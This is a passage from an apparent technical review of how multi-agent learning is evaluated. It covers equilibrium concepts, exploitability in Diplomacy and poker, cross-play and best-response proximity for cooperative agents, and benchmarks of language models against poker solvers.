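Many researchers settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium that ordinary learning does reach. Imagine a mediator who draws a complete set of policies, one per player, from a known distribution $\mu$. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player $i$ would gain by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to some fixed policy $\pi_i'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,u_i(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\,u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})$$

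If $\mu$ picks one of the $T$ rounds of a learning run at random, the right side minus the left, for the best $\pi_i'$, is player $i$'s average regret. So when every player's average regret tends to zero, the history of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in any game with any number of players. CFR has this property, and Anthony, Eccles and colleagues prove it for continuous-time fictitious play in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020). Brown and Sandholm add that CFR also eliminates strictly dominated actions, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

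The guarantee covers the history as a whole and may not hold for the separate policies extracted from it. Suppose both drivers kept left on two days out of three and right on the third. They earned 1 point every day, and the better fixed choice, always keeping left, would have earned 2/3 per day, so neither has any regret. Their average policies each keep left with probability 2/3. If the drivers choose independently from these policies, each earns 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 on average, while a driver who always keeps left against the other's average policy earns 6/9. Each can therefore gain 1/9 by deviating, and NashConv is 2/9, although the history had no regret. In a two-player zero-sum game the payoffs cancel, which is why the average policies of CFR form an equilibrium there.

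A correlated equilibrium must meet a stricter condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each player sees the mediator's instruction before deciding whether to obey, and obeying must still be best. A traffic signal that shows "both left" or "both right" with equal probability meets this condition. The history of rock-paper-scissors under fictitious play does not, because the two players in that example always made the same choice. A player told to play rock would know that the opponent had rock too and would switch to paper. The history still approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each fixed action breaks even on average against it in the long run. To reach a correlated equilibrium, a learner has to keep a stricter kind of regret small, which compares each action with the best replacement for it in hindsight.

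Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. *Securing Equal Share* points out that they still aren't unique and don't, in general, protect a player. They ensure that no player has a reason to leave the arrangement, which matters only if something, such as a signal, keeps the arrangement in place.

### Regret in a simulated game

Another way around the difficulty is to use an empirical game, which replaces the full set of policies with a short list and estimates the payoffs by simulating matches. The restricted game in PSRO is an example. Regret in an empirical game is the most a player could gain by switching to another policy on the list, so low regret does not limit how much the player could gain from a policy that isn't on it.

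Anthony and colleagues used an approximate best response to study Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies on a map of Europe and rarely win without help from a rival. In their version, players cannot talk to each other and write their orders at the same time. Each turn allows between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ combinations of orders, so an exact best response cannot be computed.

Their substitute, the sampled best response, looks one turn ahead. It draws candidate orders from one policy and several sets of opponents' orders from another, scores each resulting position with a value network, and plays the candidate with the best average score. Training starts from a network that imitates human games. In each iteration, agents play with sampled best responses, and the network then learns to predict those choices.

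Three versions differ in which opponents the best response faces and what the network imitates. In iterated best response, the agents respond to the latest network. In the "averaging network" version, one network imitates all past responses, as in neural fictitious self-play. In the "checkpoint mixture" version, the agents respond to a randomly chosen past network, which all six opponents use. Using the same network for all six preserves the correlation between opponents that the drivers lost by averaging separately.

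The table gives the average score of one player against six identical opponents. If all seven players were equal, each would average 14.3%. DipNet, the earlier state of the art, imitates human play.

| One player | Six of DipNet | Six of averaging network | Six of iterated best response | Six of checkpoint mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Averaging network | 30.1% | 13.4% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
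| Iterated best response | 23.3% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| Checkpoint mixture | 20.4% | 13.5% | 15.3% | 13.5% |

The averaging network wins the most against DipNet but does poorly against the other two trained methods, so the ranking depends on the opponents. The checkpoint mixture is the best at resisting a single outside agent. The results don't show that it does better because it preserves correlation, since the averaging network also kept imitating old, weak responses. The six opponents always come from the same training run, which gives them an advantage over an outsider. Cooperative agents have the same problem when their partners were trained separately.

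In Anthony and colleagues' empirical game, each of the seven players chooses a checkpoint from one training run to play on their behalf. They computed a quantal response equilibrium of this game, in which players favour better choices but do not always make the best one. As they added later checkpoints, most of the equilibrium's weight fell on the latest one, which suggests steady progress rather than cycling. Because finding a Nash equilibrium of the seven-player game is PPAD-complete, they also used a simpler two-player version, in which one player's checkpoint plays one country and the other's plays the remaining six. In this version, nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones.

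When one sampled best response played against six copies of a trained agent, the strongest exploiters won 48% of the time, compared with 14.3% for a seventh copy. This is only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is. The strongest exploiters' success barely changed as the agents trained, even though the agents kept getting better against one another. Exploiters that knew less about the agent and sampled only a few of its moves became less successful as training went on.

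### Teams and crowds

The odd-one-out game needs a measure that lets players deviate together. When all three players choose at random, NashConv is zero, but players 2 and 3 could raise their combined score by 1 point per game if they changed policy jointly as a team. In a team equilibrium, no team can gain from such a joint change. If there are only two teams with opposed interests, and teammates can share everything they know, the game is in effect a two-player zero-sum game, and the usual guarantees apply again. Brown and Sandholm put the video game Dota 2, with five players on each side, in this class.

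Modelling a team as one player doesn't work when teammates have information hidden from each other. In a card game where partners can't see each other's hands, the single player would have to forget one hand while playing the other. That violates perfect recall, which the tree walk and CFR both depend on. Modelling all of one player's opponents as a single team gives that player a guaranteed minimum, but it is often very pessimistic. In the odd-one-out game, that minimum is a loss of 1 point whatever the player does.

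At the other extreme are populations so large that no individual matters much. In a mean-field game, many identical agents interact only through the overall distribution of what the others do. If there are $N$ agents and all follow the policy $\pi$, the exploitability is

$$\sup_{\pi'}\;\big[J_1(\pi',\pi,\dots,\pi) - J_1(\pi,\pi,\dots,\pi)\big]$$

where $J_1$ is the expected total reward of one agent. It certifies that no single agent gains by leaving the crowd. It covers neither groups of deviators nor the welfare of the crowd.

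*Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) trains such policies from recorded data for up to 10,000 agents. One of its test games, the Ising model, extends the drivers' problem to many agents. Agents on a grid choose up or down and earn more for matching their neighbours. If all choose at random, no agent can gain by changing alone, so exploitability is zero, but the average reward is also zero.

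One paper estimates exploitability by fixing the policy of all agents but one and training that agent separately with two policy-gradient methods and a greedy rule that looks one step ahead. Each method gets 50,000 practice runs, and the best of the three results is used. On the paper's normalised scale, exploitability at 10,000 agents is below 0.02 in the Ising model and in Gaussian Squeeze, a game about dividing a shared load, and below 0.05 in Battle, a fight between two armies. It falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, the rate the paper's theory predicts, then levels off, which the paper attributes to training error.

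These figures are lower bounds, and the paper's normalization makes them look smaller. It divides the gain by $r_{\max}H/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $H$ the planning horizon and $\gamma$ the discount factor. A discounted total cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the divisor is $H$ times too large, and $H$ is 100 in Battle. A value below 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that a deviating agent gains less than 5%. The weaker two of the three deviators reached at least 94% of the strongest one's result, but methods that miss the same deviations would also agree closely. For Battle, the paper reports how much a whole army could gain by switching policy while its enemy's policy stays fixed. The part of the gap that arises between the armies does not shrink as the armies grow.

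### Pluribus

For six-player no-limit hold'em, Brown and Sandholm did not aim for an equilibrium, arguing that no solution concept was convincing in such games. Instead, they built Pluribus to consistently beat strong humans. It learns a basic strategy by playing against copies of itself using a sampling form of CFR, which guarantees neither an equilibrium nor safety with six players. Computing this strategy took eight days on a 64-core server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing. During play, Pluribus improves the strategy with a search that lets every player switch among four continuation strategies, so predictable plans do worse.

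In the main test, 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker took turns filling five seats against one copy of Pluribus. Pluribus won 48 mbb per game over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. Facebook AI put this at about $5 a hand if each chip is worth a dollar. In a second test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 32 mbb per game on average, with a standard error of 15. Both tests used a technique that removes much of the effect of luck. Both margins are significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, though the first is less than two standard errors above zero.

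The second test has the form of an exploitability measurement, because each professional played alone against five copies of Pluribus. A sixth copy would have broken even on average, and both professionals lost, so the test gives only the trivial lower bound of zero on exploitability. Brown and Sandholm interpret Pluribus's steady results as a sign that the humans found no weakness to exploit. This is weak evidence, because each professional played only a few thousand hands and KataGo's blind spot went unnoticed for years.

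Poker may also be an easy test of many-player play. Anthony and colleagues observe that its rules strictly forbid collusion and that players often fold early until only two remain, so much of the game resembles the two-player case. In Diplomacy, by contrast, two-player situations are rare and alliances decide the game.

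## What serves as a reference point when agents must cooperate?

Exploitability assumes an opponent who wants the agent to lose. A fully cooperative game has no such opponent because every player receives the same payoff, and treating the partner as one gives a useless measure. For example, if two cooks can finish a soup only by passing ingredients across a counter, one cook who stands still brings the score to zero whatever the other does, so every policy has the same worst case.

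When agents must cooperate, a partner's mistakes can also hurt an agent, whereas an opponent's mistakes cannot hurt an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) gives an example with shared payoffs. The agent chooses a branch where both players would get 8 points if its partner played sensibly, but the partner errs and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

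We can still compare the result of a team that trains and plays together with the best result any team could achieve, but when an agent plays with unfamiliar partners, what counts as a good result depends on who those partners are.

### The best joint return

The best joint return is the highest average payoff that any set of policies, one per agent, can earn when each agent acts only on its own observations. If researchers knew this value, they could score a team by how far it falls short, much as they score poker strategies by exploitability. However, they can compute the best joint return only for tiny problems.

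Planning is difficult when cooperating agents see different things. Planning for one decision-maker who sees everything takes polynomial time. One who sees only part of the situation can still summarize all past observations as probabilities over the hidden states, but planning becomes harder (PSPACE-complete). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the further difficulty of planning for two such agents to the lack of a summary they could share. Each must allow for what the other may have seen and how the other would react to it, so a joint plan must specify an action for every private history. An agent that receives one of two signals before each of 20 moves has about two million possible histories, and each further move doubles the number.

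Bernstein and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013; journal version 2002) that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete. A solution to a problem in NEXP can be so long that checking it takes exponential time. Theorists have proved that no polynomial-time method solves every problem in NEXP, so this result, unlike the PPAD result for Nash equilibria, definitely rules out a fast general method.

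Some special cases are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for certain goal-directed tasks in which neither agent's actions affect the other's situation or observations. The team can also be treated as a single decision-maker again if a channel makes every observation public.

For larger problems, the reference is the best score anyone has reached. The usual example is Hanabi, a card game in which players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colour and rank. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 24.61 for a search method called SPARTA. Some shuffles make 25 impossible, so the best possible average lies between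 24.61 and a little under 25.

### Cross-play

A team can come close to the best joint return with conventions that no outsider would understand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, show this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they pull the same lever, earning 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1. Agents paired from separate training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they earn about 0.11 on average.

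Researchers test for this with cross-play, in which they repeat the whole training run with different random seeds and pair agents from different runs. Let $J_{ij}$ be the average return when run $i$ supplies the first player and run $j$ the second. With $S$ runs,

$$\text{self-play} = \frac1S\sum_i J_{ii}, \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\ne j} J_{ij}$$

Lanctot and colleagues called the matrix of all the $J_{ij}$ a joint-policy correlation matrix and summarised it by the proportional loss, which is self-play minus cross-play, divided by self-play. The table shows their 2017 results for pairs of agents in simple grid worlds. Independent learners treat the other agent as part of the environment. The last column is for a parallel version of PSRO.

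| Game | Independent learners, same run | Independent learners, different runs | Loss | Parallel PSRO, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 26.63 |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 23.45 |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.90 |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 138.74 |
| Finding a destination | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 91.49 |

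(For the middle map, the printed averages give a loss of 60.7%, not 62.5%.) Laser tag isn't cooperative, since players score by tagging each other, but the agents had fitted their behaviour to one partner. The loss grows with the size of the map because players see less of it. In the last two games the loss is close to zero because the players hardly need each other.

The loss measures how much worse agents do with strangers than with their own partners, so agents with no loss can still score lower than others. In the destination game, the PSRO agents had no loss, but with strangers they scored 14% lower than the independent learners did.

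### Other-Play and what it fixes

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play to prevent conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. During training, it shows each agent a randomly relabelled copy of the game. In Hanabi, it shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a private rule such as "a red hint means play your newest card" stops working. In the lever game, the nine better levers are interchangeable, so the agents learn to pull the one with a payoff of 0.9, and they get that payoff with partners from any run of the same method.

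In Hanabi experiments with Other-Play, all four training methods scored about 24 in self-play. The standard method scored 2.52 in cross-play, and adding Other-Play raised this to 15.32. Training the agents to predict which cards were playable instead gave 17.65, and combining the two additions gave 22.07. Other-Play removes only the symmetries that the designer lists. For example, one agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same however the colours are shuffled.

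Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, each of whom played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 and the self-play agent 9.15, and Other-Play did better on 15 of 20 decks. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents trained from other seeds, so its cross-play score was a poor predictor of its score with people.

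These scores are now mainly of historical interest, as are most results from the original Overcooked, a kitchen game that Carroll and colleagues built from a commercial video game. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that the original game's cross-play gaps come largely from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. An agent whose partner leaves a plate on an unusual counter may never have seen that position. The researchers therefore started training games from positions reached when different agents played together, but never trained two different agents together. In a layout where neither cook can finish a soup alone, cross-play scores rose from 138 to 193 while self-play scores stayed at about 200. Wide experience alone is not enough to coordinate in their new version of the game, which hides the recipe from some players and restricts what each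 can see.

Another doubt about cross-play is that the runs share all their code, while real strangers would not. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 variants of Other-Play for the cooperative card game Yokai, trained eight runs of each, and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between runs of the same variant and 4.85 between runs of different variants. This supports the usual shortcut of testing only runs that share code, but only for one method and one game.

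### Programs written by language models

The highest cross-play scores on the newer benchmarks come from programs that language models wrote. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave each model the rules, a coding tool and two hours. The model wrote a policy as ordinary code, tested it in self-play, and revised it. Each model had six runs, with a differently worded prompt for each run and no access to the other runs' work. The table gives scores on the six layouts of OvercookedV2.

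| Layout | Self-play training, own partner | Self-play training, cross-play | Best of four earlier methods, cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1, own partner | Claude Fable 5.1, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated recipe, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Demonstrated recipe, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded signals, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded signals, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 158 | 130 |
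| Convention formed in play, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 174 | 172 |
| Convention formed in play, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 231 | 218 |

The programs also worked with programs by other models, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Weaker models' programs scored lower.

Two runs of one language model share a background, unlike the players in Hu and colleagues' formal setting. Language models are trained on much of the same text, which may lead them to the same obvious choice, much as two people who lose each other in a city may think of the same meeting place. Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models already knew the benchmark. Both Claude models could name all six layouts. GPT-6 Astra could name none, but its programs also beat every earlier method. The programs remained compatible on two newly designed layouts. Memorised solutions therefore don't explain the result,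 though shared background may well contribute to it.

### The share of a best response

Cross-play gives a return but no indication of how much was possible with that partner. The natural reference is the best response to the partner. If the agent plays $\pi$ and the partner plays $\sigma$, best-response proximity is

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi,\sigma) = \frac{J(\pi,\sigma)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(\sigma),\sigma)}$$

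where $J$ is the average return and $\mathrm{BR}(\sigma)$ the best response to $\sigma$. Suppose an agent cooks with two partners. A skilled partner and its best response earn 200, and the partner and our agent earn 150, a proximity of 0.75. A slow partner could earn 60 with its best response and earns 54 with our agent, a proximity of 0.9. A rival agent earns 190 with the skilled partner and 15 with the slow one, or 0.95 and 0.25. The average returns are almost equal, at 102 and 102.5, because the skilled partner dominates them. The average proximities are 0.825 and 0.6, which reveals that the rival wastes most of what the slow partner could contribute. A partner who makes every score zero has no defined proximity, so the evaluator has to leave it out.

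As with exploitability, the best response normally has to be learned, and a poorly learned one makes the agent look better than it is. If the learned response to the skilled partner earned only 160, our agent's proximity would appear to be 0.94.

Taking the worst case over all partners doesn't work for this ratio either. If all ten levers are worth 1 point, each lever has a partner who always pulls it, and the best response to that partner earns 1. Any policy pulls at least one lever no more than a tenth of the time, so no agent can guarantee a proximity above 0.1, and an agent that chooses at random already guarantees 0.1. A useful score therefore has to be measured against a particular set of partners.

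Carroll and colleagues (2019) used an approximate best response as the reference point. They trained two models to imitate different halves of a set of human games, used the first as a training partner, and tested agents with the second. Their "gold standard" was an agent trained directly with the second model. Agents trained by self-play scored far below this agent, while agents trained with the first model came closer. The gold standard earned less than self-play agents earn with copies of themselves, because the imitated humans make mistakes, so the best joint return would have been an unfair reference.

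Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, introduced best-response proximity under that name, along with a way to choose the partners:

1. Invent many reward functions that add bonuses or penalties for particular events to the game's own score.
2. For each one, train a partner who receives the altered reward together with an agent who receives the ordinary one. The second agent is an approximate best response to the first.
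3. Count how often each event happens when a best response plays, and use the counts to compare the best responses with one another.
4. Select the set of partners whose best responses differ the most, and add weaker, earlier versions of them.

The selection compares partners' best responses because two partners can behave differently and still call for the same reply. It measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix of similarities between these best responses. For two best responses scaled to unit length, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, where $s$ is their similarity, so a second partner that needs the same reply as the first adds no diversity.

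The choice of test partners affected how closely rankings of training methods matched those from play with people. Wang and colleagues ranked five methods by their results with people in two Overcooked layouts. Rankings from their own set of test partners had correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 with the human ones, compared with 0.90 and 0.60 for models that imitated humans and 0.70 and 0.10 for partners trained by self-play. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because with only five methods, swapping two adjacent methods lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90. In a small football game, plain self-play reached 20% of the best response's return, while five methods that train with varied partners reached 75 to 81%, too close together to rank.

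### Mixed motives

Most social situations mix cooperation and competition. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a test suite of games for two to sixteen players, ranging from fully cooperative to fully competitive. Agents may train without limit in a game's world, called the substrate. In the test, they share it with a background population of agents they have never met. The score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the background players.

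The proportion of tested agents to unfamiliar players varies across more than 80 test scenarios. In some, the tested agents are the majority, which shows whether they keep cooperating alongside a few unfamiliar players. In others, they are a minority that has to adapt to the other players' conventions. Other scenarios use copies of one agent for every player.

The game Clean Up shows why one arrangement isn't enough. Players earn points for picking berries but not for cleaning the river, and the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty. An agent that only picks berries would do well as a visitor among cleaners, but a world full of its copies would soon have no berries. The main score leaves out the background players' returns, so it would also miss the harm such a visitor does to them. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting those returns separately. They found that agents trained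 for the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar players than agents trained for individual reward.

Melting Pot's main score is a return, which is not divided by the return a best response would earn. Because the background population is frozen, one could train an approximate best response to it, so the obstacle to adding this reference is the compute required.

### Who counts as a partner

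All these scores depend on the set of partners, which is their weakness. The table shows two-player Hanabi results from Chirra and colleagues. One set of test partners is a pair of bots that Dizdarević and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 human games. The other is the Will-Hanabi bot, a community program that follows written conventions popular with online players.

| Agent | Own partner | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
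|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO by self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| The same with a large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

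The PPO agent with a large entropy bonus has the best cross-play score and the worst score with the bots trained on human games. Its runs all converge on the same way of playing, which differs from how people play. Off-Belief Learning, a method that limits how much agents read into each other's past moves, does well with one kind of human-like partner and badly with the other. Giving Claude the conventions greatly raised its score with the bot that follows them and slightly lowered its score with the other bots.

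In the last row, the Will-Hanabi bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, less than it scores with the guided network. A copy of the partner is thus not necessarily the best response to that partner, and using the copy's score as the reference would give the network a proximity of 104%.

The bots trained on human games are the closest thing to a standard human partner, but they are still models. In two-player games, they pick the same move as the human player 63% of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate test is play with real people, which they leave to future work.

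A partner set can also leave out ordinary people. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), an agent trained with partners who cooked onion soup, the most profitable recipe. When a person chose to cook only tomato soup, the agent kept adding onions and produced worthless soups.

Nobody has a best-response oracle for human partners, because a person can't be frozen and replayed for millions of practice games, and people change as they play. Carroll and colleagues had 60 people each play with one of their agents. Agents trained with the imitation model did better than self-play agents overall, but by less than in simulation. They suspect that people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them, which the imitation model could not do in simulation. A true best response to such a person would have to account for that learning.

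It is also unclear how well rankings from artificial partners carry over to people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test this directly, and describes a planned study in which 100 participants each play with four kinds of agent.

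## Can language-model agents be measured against these baselines?

Researchers can freeze a language model, unlike a human partner, and query it as many times as their budget allows, so in principle they can compute a best response to it. That requires the probability of every action at every information set, and a language model has no table of these probabilities. If an open-weight model answers immediately with a single word, its output layer gives the probability of that word. A model that reasons first can reach the same action through many different chains of reasoning, so the only way to learn how often it takes that action is to query it many times and count.

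These frequencies also depend on the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) tested three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, and measured how often each model chose the same action regardless of what it observed. In Kuhn poker, OLMo did so at every decision under the final prompt, but at no more than 37% of decisions under an earlier prompt. Mistral changed in the opposite direction. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely reply, the action never varied in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. At temperature 0.2, that number fell to 5.

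Memory is a bigger obstacle because it turns separate hands into one long game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes poker matches in which models play 100 hands in a row, see the full text of the earlier hands, and learn both players' cards after each one. Under these rules, even a hand of Kuhn poker can end in 30 ways, from six deals and five betting sequences. Ten hands can therefore produce about 590 trillion different records, and a model may play differently after each. Exploitability per hand makes sense only for a model that plays each hand without memory of earlier ones.

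### Filling in the table

For a model without memory in a small game, the procedure is:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the temperature, the amount of reasoning and a rule for illegal replies.
2. Describe each information set in words and ask for an action $n$ times, starting a new conversation each time.
3. Use the share of replies that choose an action as its probability.
4. Run the exact best-response computation on the resulting table.

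With $n = 385$, the 95% margin of error on each probability is at most about ±0.05. The next table gives the number of calls this takes. The information-set counts come from *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), except the larger Leduc figure, which comes from *StratFormer*.

| Game | Information sets | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 4,620 |
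| Leduc poker, suits merged | 288 | 110,880 |
| Leduc poker, suits distinct | 936 | 360,360 |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | 24,576 | 9.5 million |

The larger Leduc table is safer because a language model might play a heart differently from a spade. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands of no-limit hold'em at its highest reasoning setting, or 38 cents a hand. If one decision in a small game cost a tenth as much as one of those hands, the Kuhn table would cost under $200 and the larger Leduc table nearly $14,000.

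Some of these calls are unnecessary. If player 1 always bets the queen in Kuhn poker, it never has to respond to a bet while holding that card, so the table entry for that situation does not affect exploitability. At temperature 0, one reply per information set is enough, so twelve calls complete the Kuhn table. The result then applies only to the model at temperature 0, which cannot randomise.

Sampling also makes a good policy look worse than it is, because the best response exploits noise in the counts as well as any real weakness. A model that played rock-paper-scissors perfectly would appear exploitable by about 0.085 per game after 100 samples and 0.042 after 400. Researchers can correct for this by choosing the best response using half of the samples and measuring its winnings on the other half. On average, this second estimate is no higher than the true exploitability, and the first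 is no lower.

Published exploitability figures for language models come mostly from matrix games. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes training models to answer a payoff matrix with a strategy, using only games with two or three actions per player, and testing them on games with five to seven. The share of answers with an exploitability below 0.10 rose from 2% to 61% after training on solver-labelled examples. Training with exploitability as the only reward reached 37% on average, but 14% in the worst run. Scoring a written strategy avoids repeated sampling, but a model that writes "one third each" for rock-paper-scissors may still choose rock every time.

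Sampling a model's actions can give unstable results. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of open-weight models, includes a game in which one of the row player's actions is better whatever the opponent does. In that game, an 8-billion-parameter model's distance from equilibrium was 1.39 when it gave its most likely reply. Over three rounds of sampling at temperature 0.7, the distance averaged 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.70.

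Kingston and colleagues logged about 1.2 million decisions made without memory, but none of their eight scores measures exploitability. The closest is the value that a model's actions lose against the CFR+ reference policy. Across 180 combinations of model, game, opponent and memory setting, the models did clearly better than a random player in 100 and clearly worse in 39. The models were small and none was trained for reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

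### Agreement with a solver

Nobody can record a model's strategy for every situation in full hold'em, so researchers use substitute measures. The easiest is to choose a set of situations, use a solver to find the best action in each, and count how often the model picks the same one. *PokerBench*, from 2025, contains 11,000 such situations. GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5 and several Llama and Gemma models all fell short of optimal play, though fine-tuning improved them.

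In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for a three-player poker tournament format, using 320,000 decisions by a professional and 270,000 hands from a solver. The final model agreed with the solver in 78% of test decisions, counting bets within half a big blind of each other as the same. They note that nobody can reach 100%, because a strong player may raise with a hand 70% of the time and call with it the other 30%.

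Always choosing the solver's most frequent action would not make a policy safe either. In the equilibrium of Kuhn poker worked out earlier, player 1 always checks and, with the queen, calls a bet one time in three. Suppose a model folds the queen to every bet and plays the other cards correctly. It then matches the solver's most frequent action at every decision, and it loses 1/18 of a chip per hand to an equilibrium opponent, the same as equilibrium play would. But against an opponent who bluffs with every jack, it loses 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times as much.

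*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* suggests that models might learn such habits because their training data come largely from people, and human examples seldom contain all the probabilities that an equilibrium requires.

Comparing whole distributions solves part of the problem. Kingston and colleagues use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For the model that always folds the queen, the distance at that decision is 1/3. But a mismatch may arise only because the model follows another equilibrium, and the distance doesn't measure how much a mistake reduces the model's expected payoff.

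SpinGPT illustrates the last point. Its first version matched the professional's exact action in 80% of decisions from tournaments that begin with stacks of 25 big blinds. It lost heavily to Slumbot with stacks of 200 big blinds because it went all-in far too often. After Maugin and Cazenave replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones, it won 134 ± 129 mbb per hand over 30,000 hands.

### Matches against an equilibrium agent

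Early benchmarks relied on match results. GTBench (2024) had language models play ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and negotiation. Kingston and colleagues describe its main score as an outcome-based measure of relative advantage. Such a score depends on the opponents, so later work has turned to opponents that play close to equilibrium.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (February 2026), Dai, Lin and colleagues tested eight language models at Leduc poker against a CFR+ policy and three agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each pairing played 100 games, with the deals repeated and the seats swapped. All eight models lost to CFR+, by totals of 8 to 114 chips. GPT-4.1-mini won 60.5 chips from one of the learned agents but lost 24 to CFR+. GPT-4o and o4-mini had the smallest losses to CFR+, 8 chips each, which could easily be luck over so few games.

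In a study published in March 2026, Provost and colleagues offer a stronger test in no-limit hold'em. Each language model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard's agent, without tools or memory of earlier hands. The agent computes an approximate equilibrium as it plays, and it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. A statistical correction for luck made each model's 5,000 hands as informative as about 50,000 ordinary ones.

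*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same opponent in May 2026 but gave the models expert advice. A program classifies the situation by the cards, the betting so far and the stack sizes, then selects relevant advice from a library that experienced players wrote. The library covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The program also rules out actions that make little sense, and the model chooses among the rest. The table shows losses to GTO Wizard's agent in mbb per hand.

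| Agent | Standard prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 |
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning | 160 ± 30 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 178 ± 37 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 ± 45 | |
| Always fold | 646 ± 33 | |
| GPT-4 | 1,362 ± 256 | |
| Always call | 2,411 ± 262 | |

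(Provost and colleagues give a margin of ±86, not ±44, for Claude Opus 4.6.) PokerSkill cut the losses by 49 to 61%, although the improvement is least certain for Claude Opus 4.7 because of its wide margin. The advice changed the result for Claude Opus 4.6 by 124 mbb per hand, more than the gap between that model and GPT-5.5 under the standard prompt, so each score in this table reflects both the model and its prompt.

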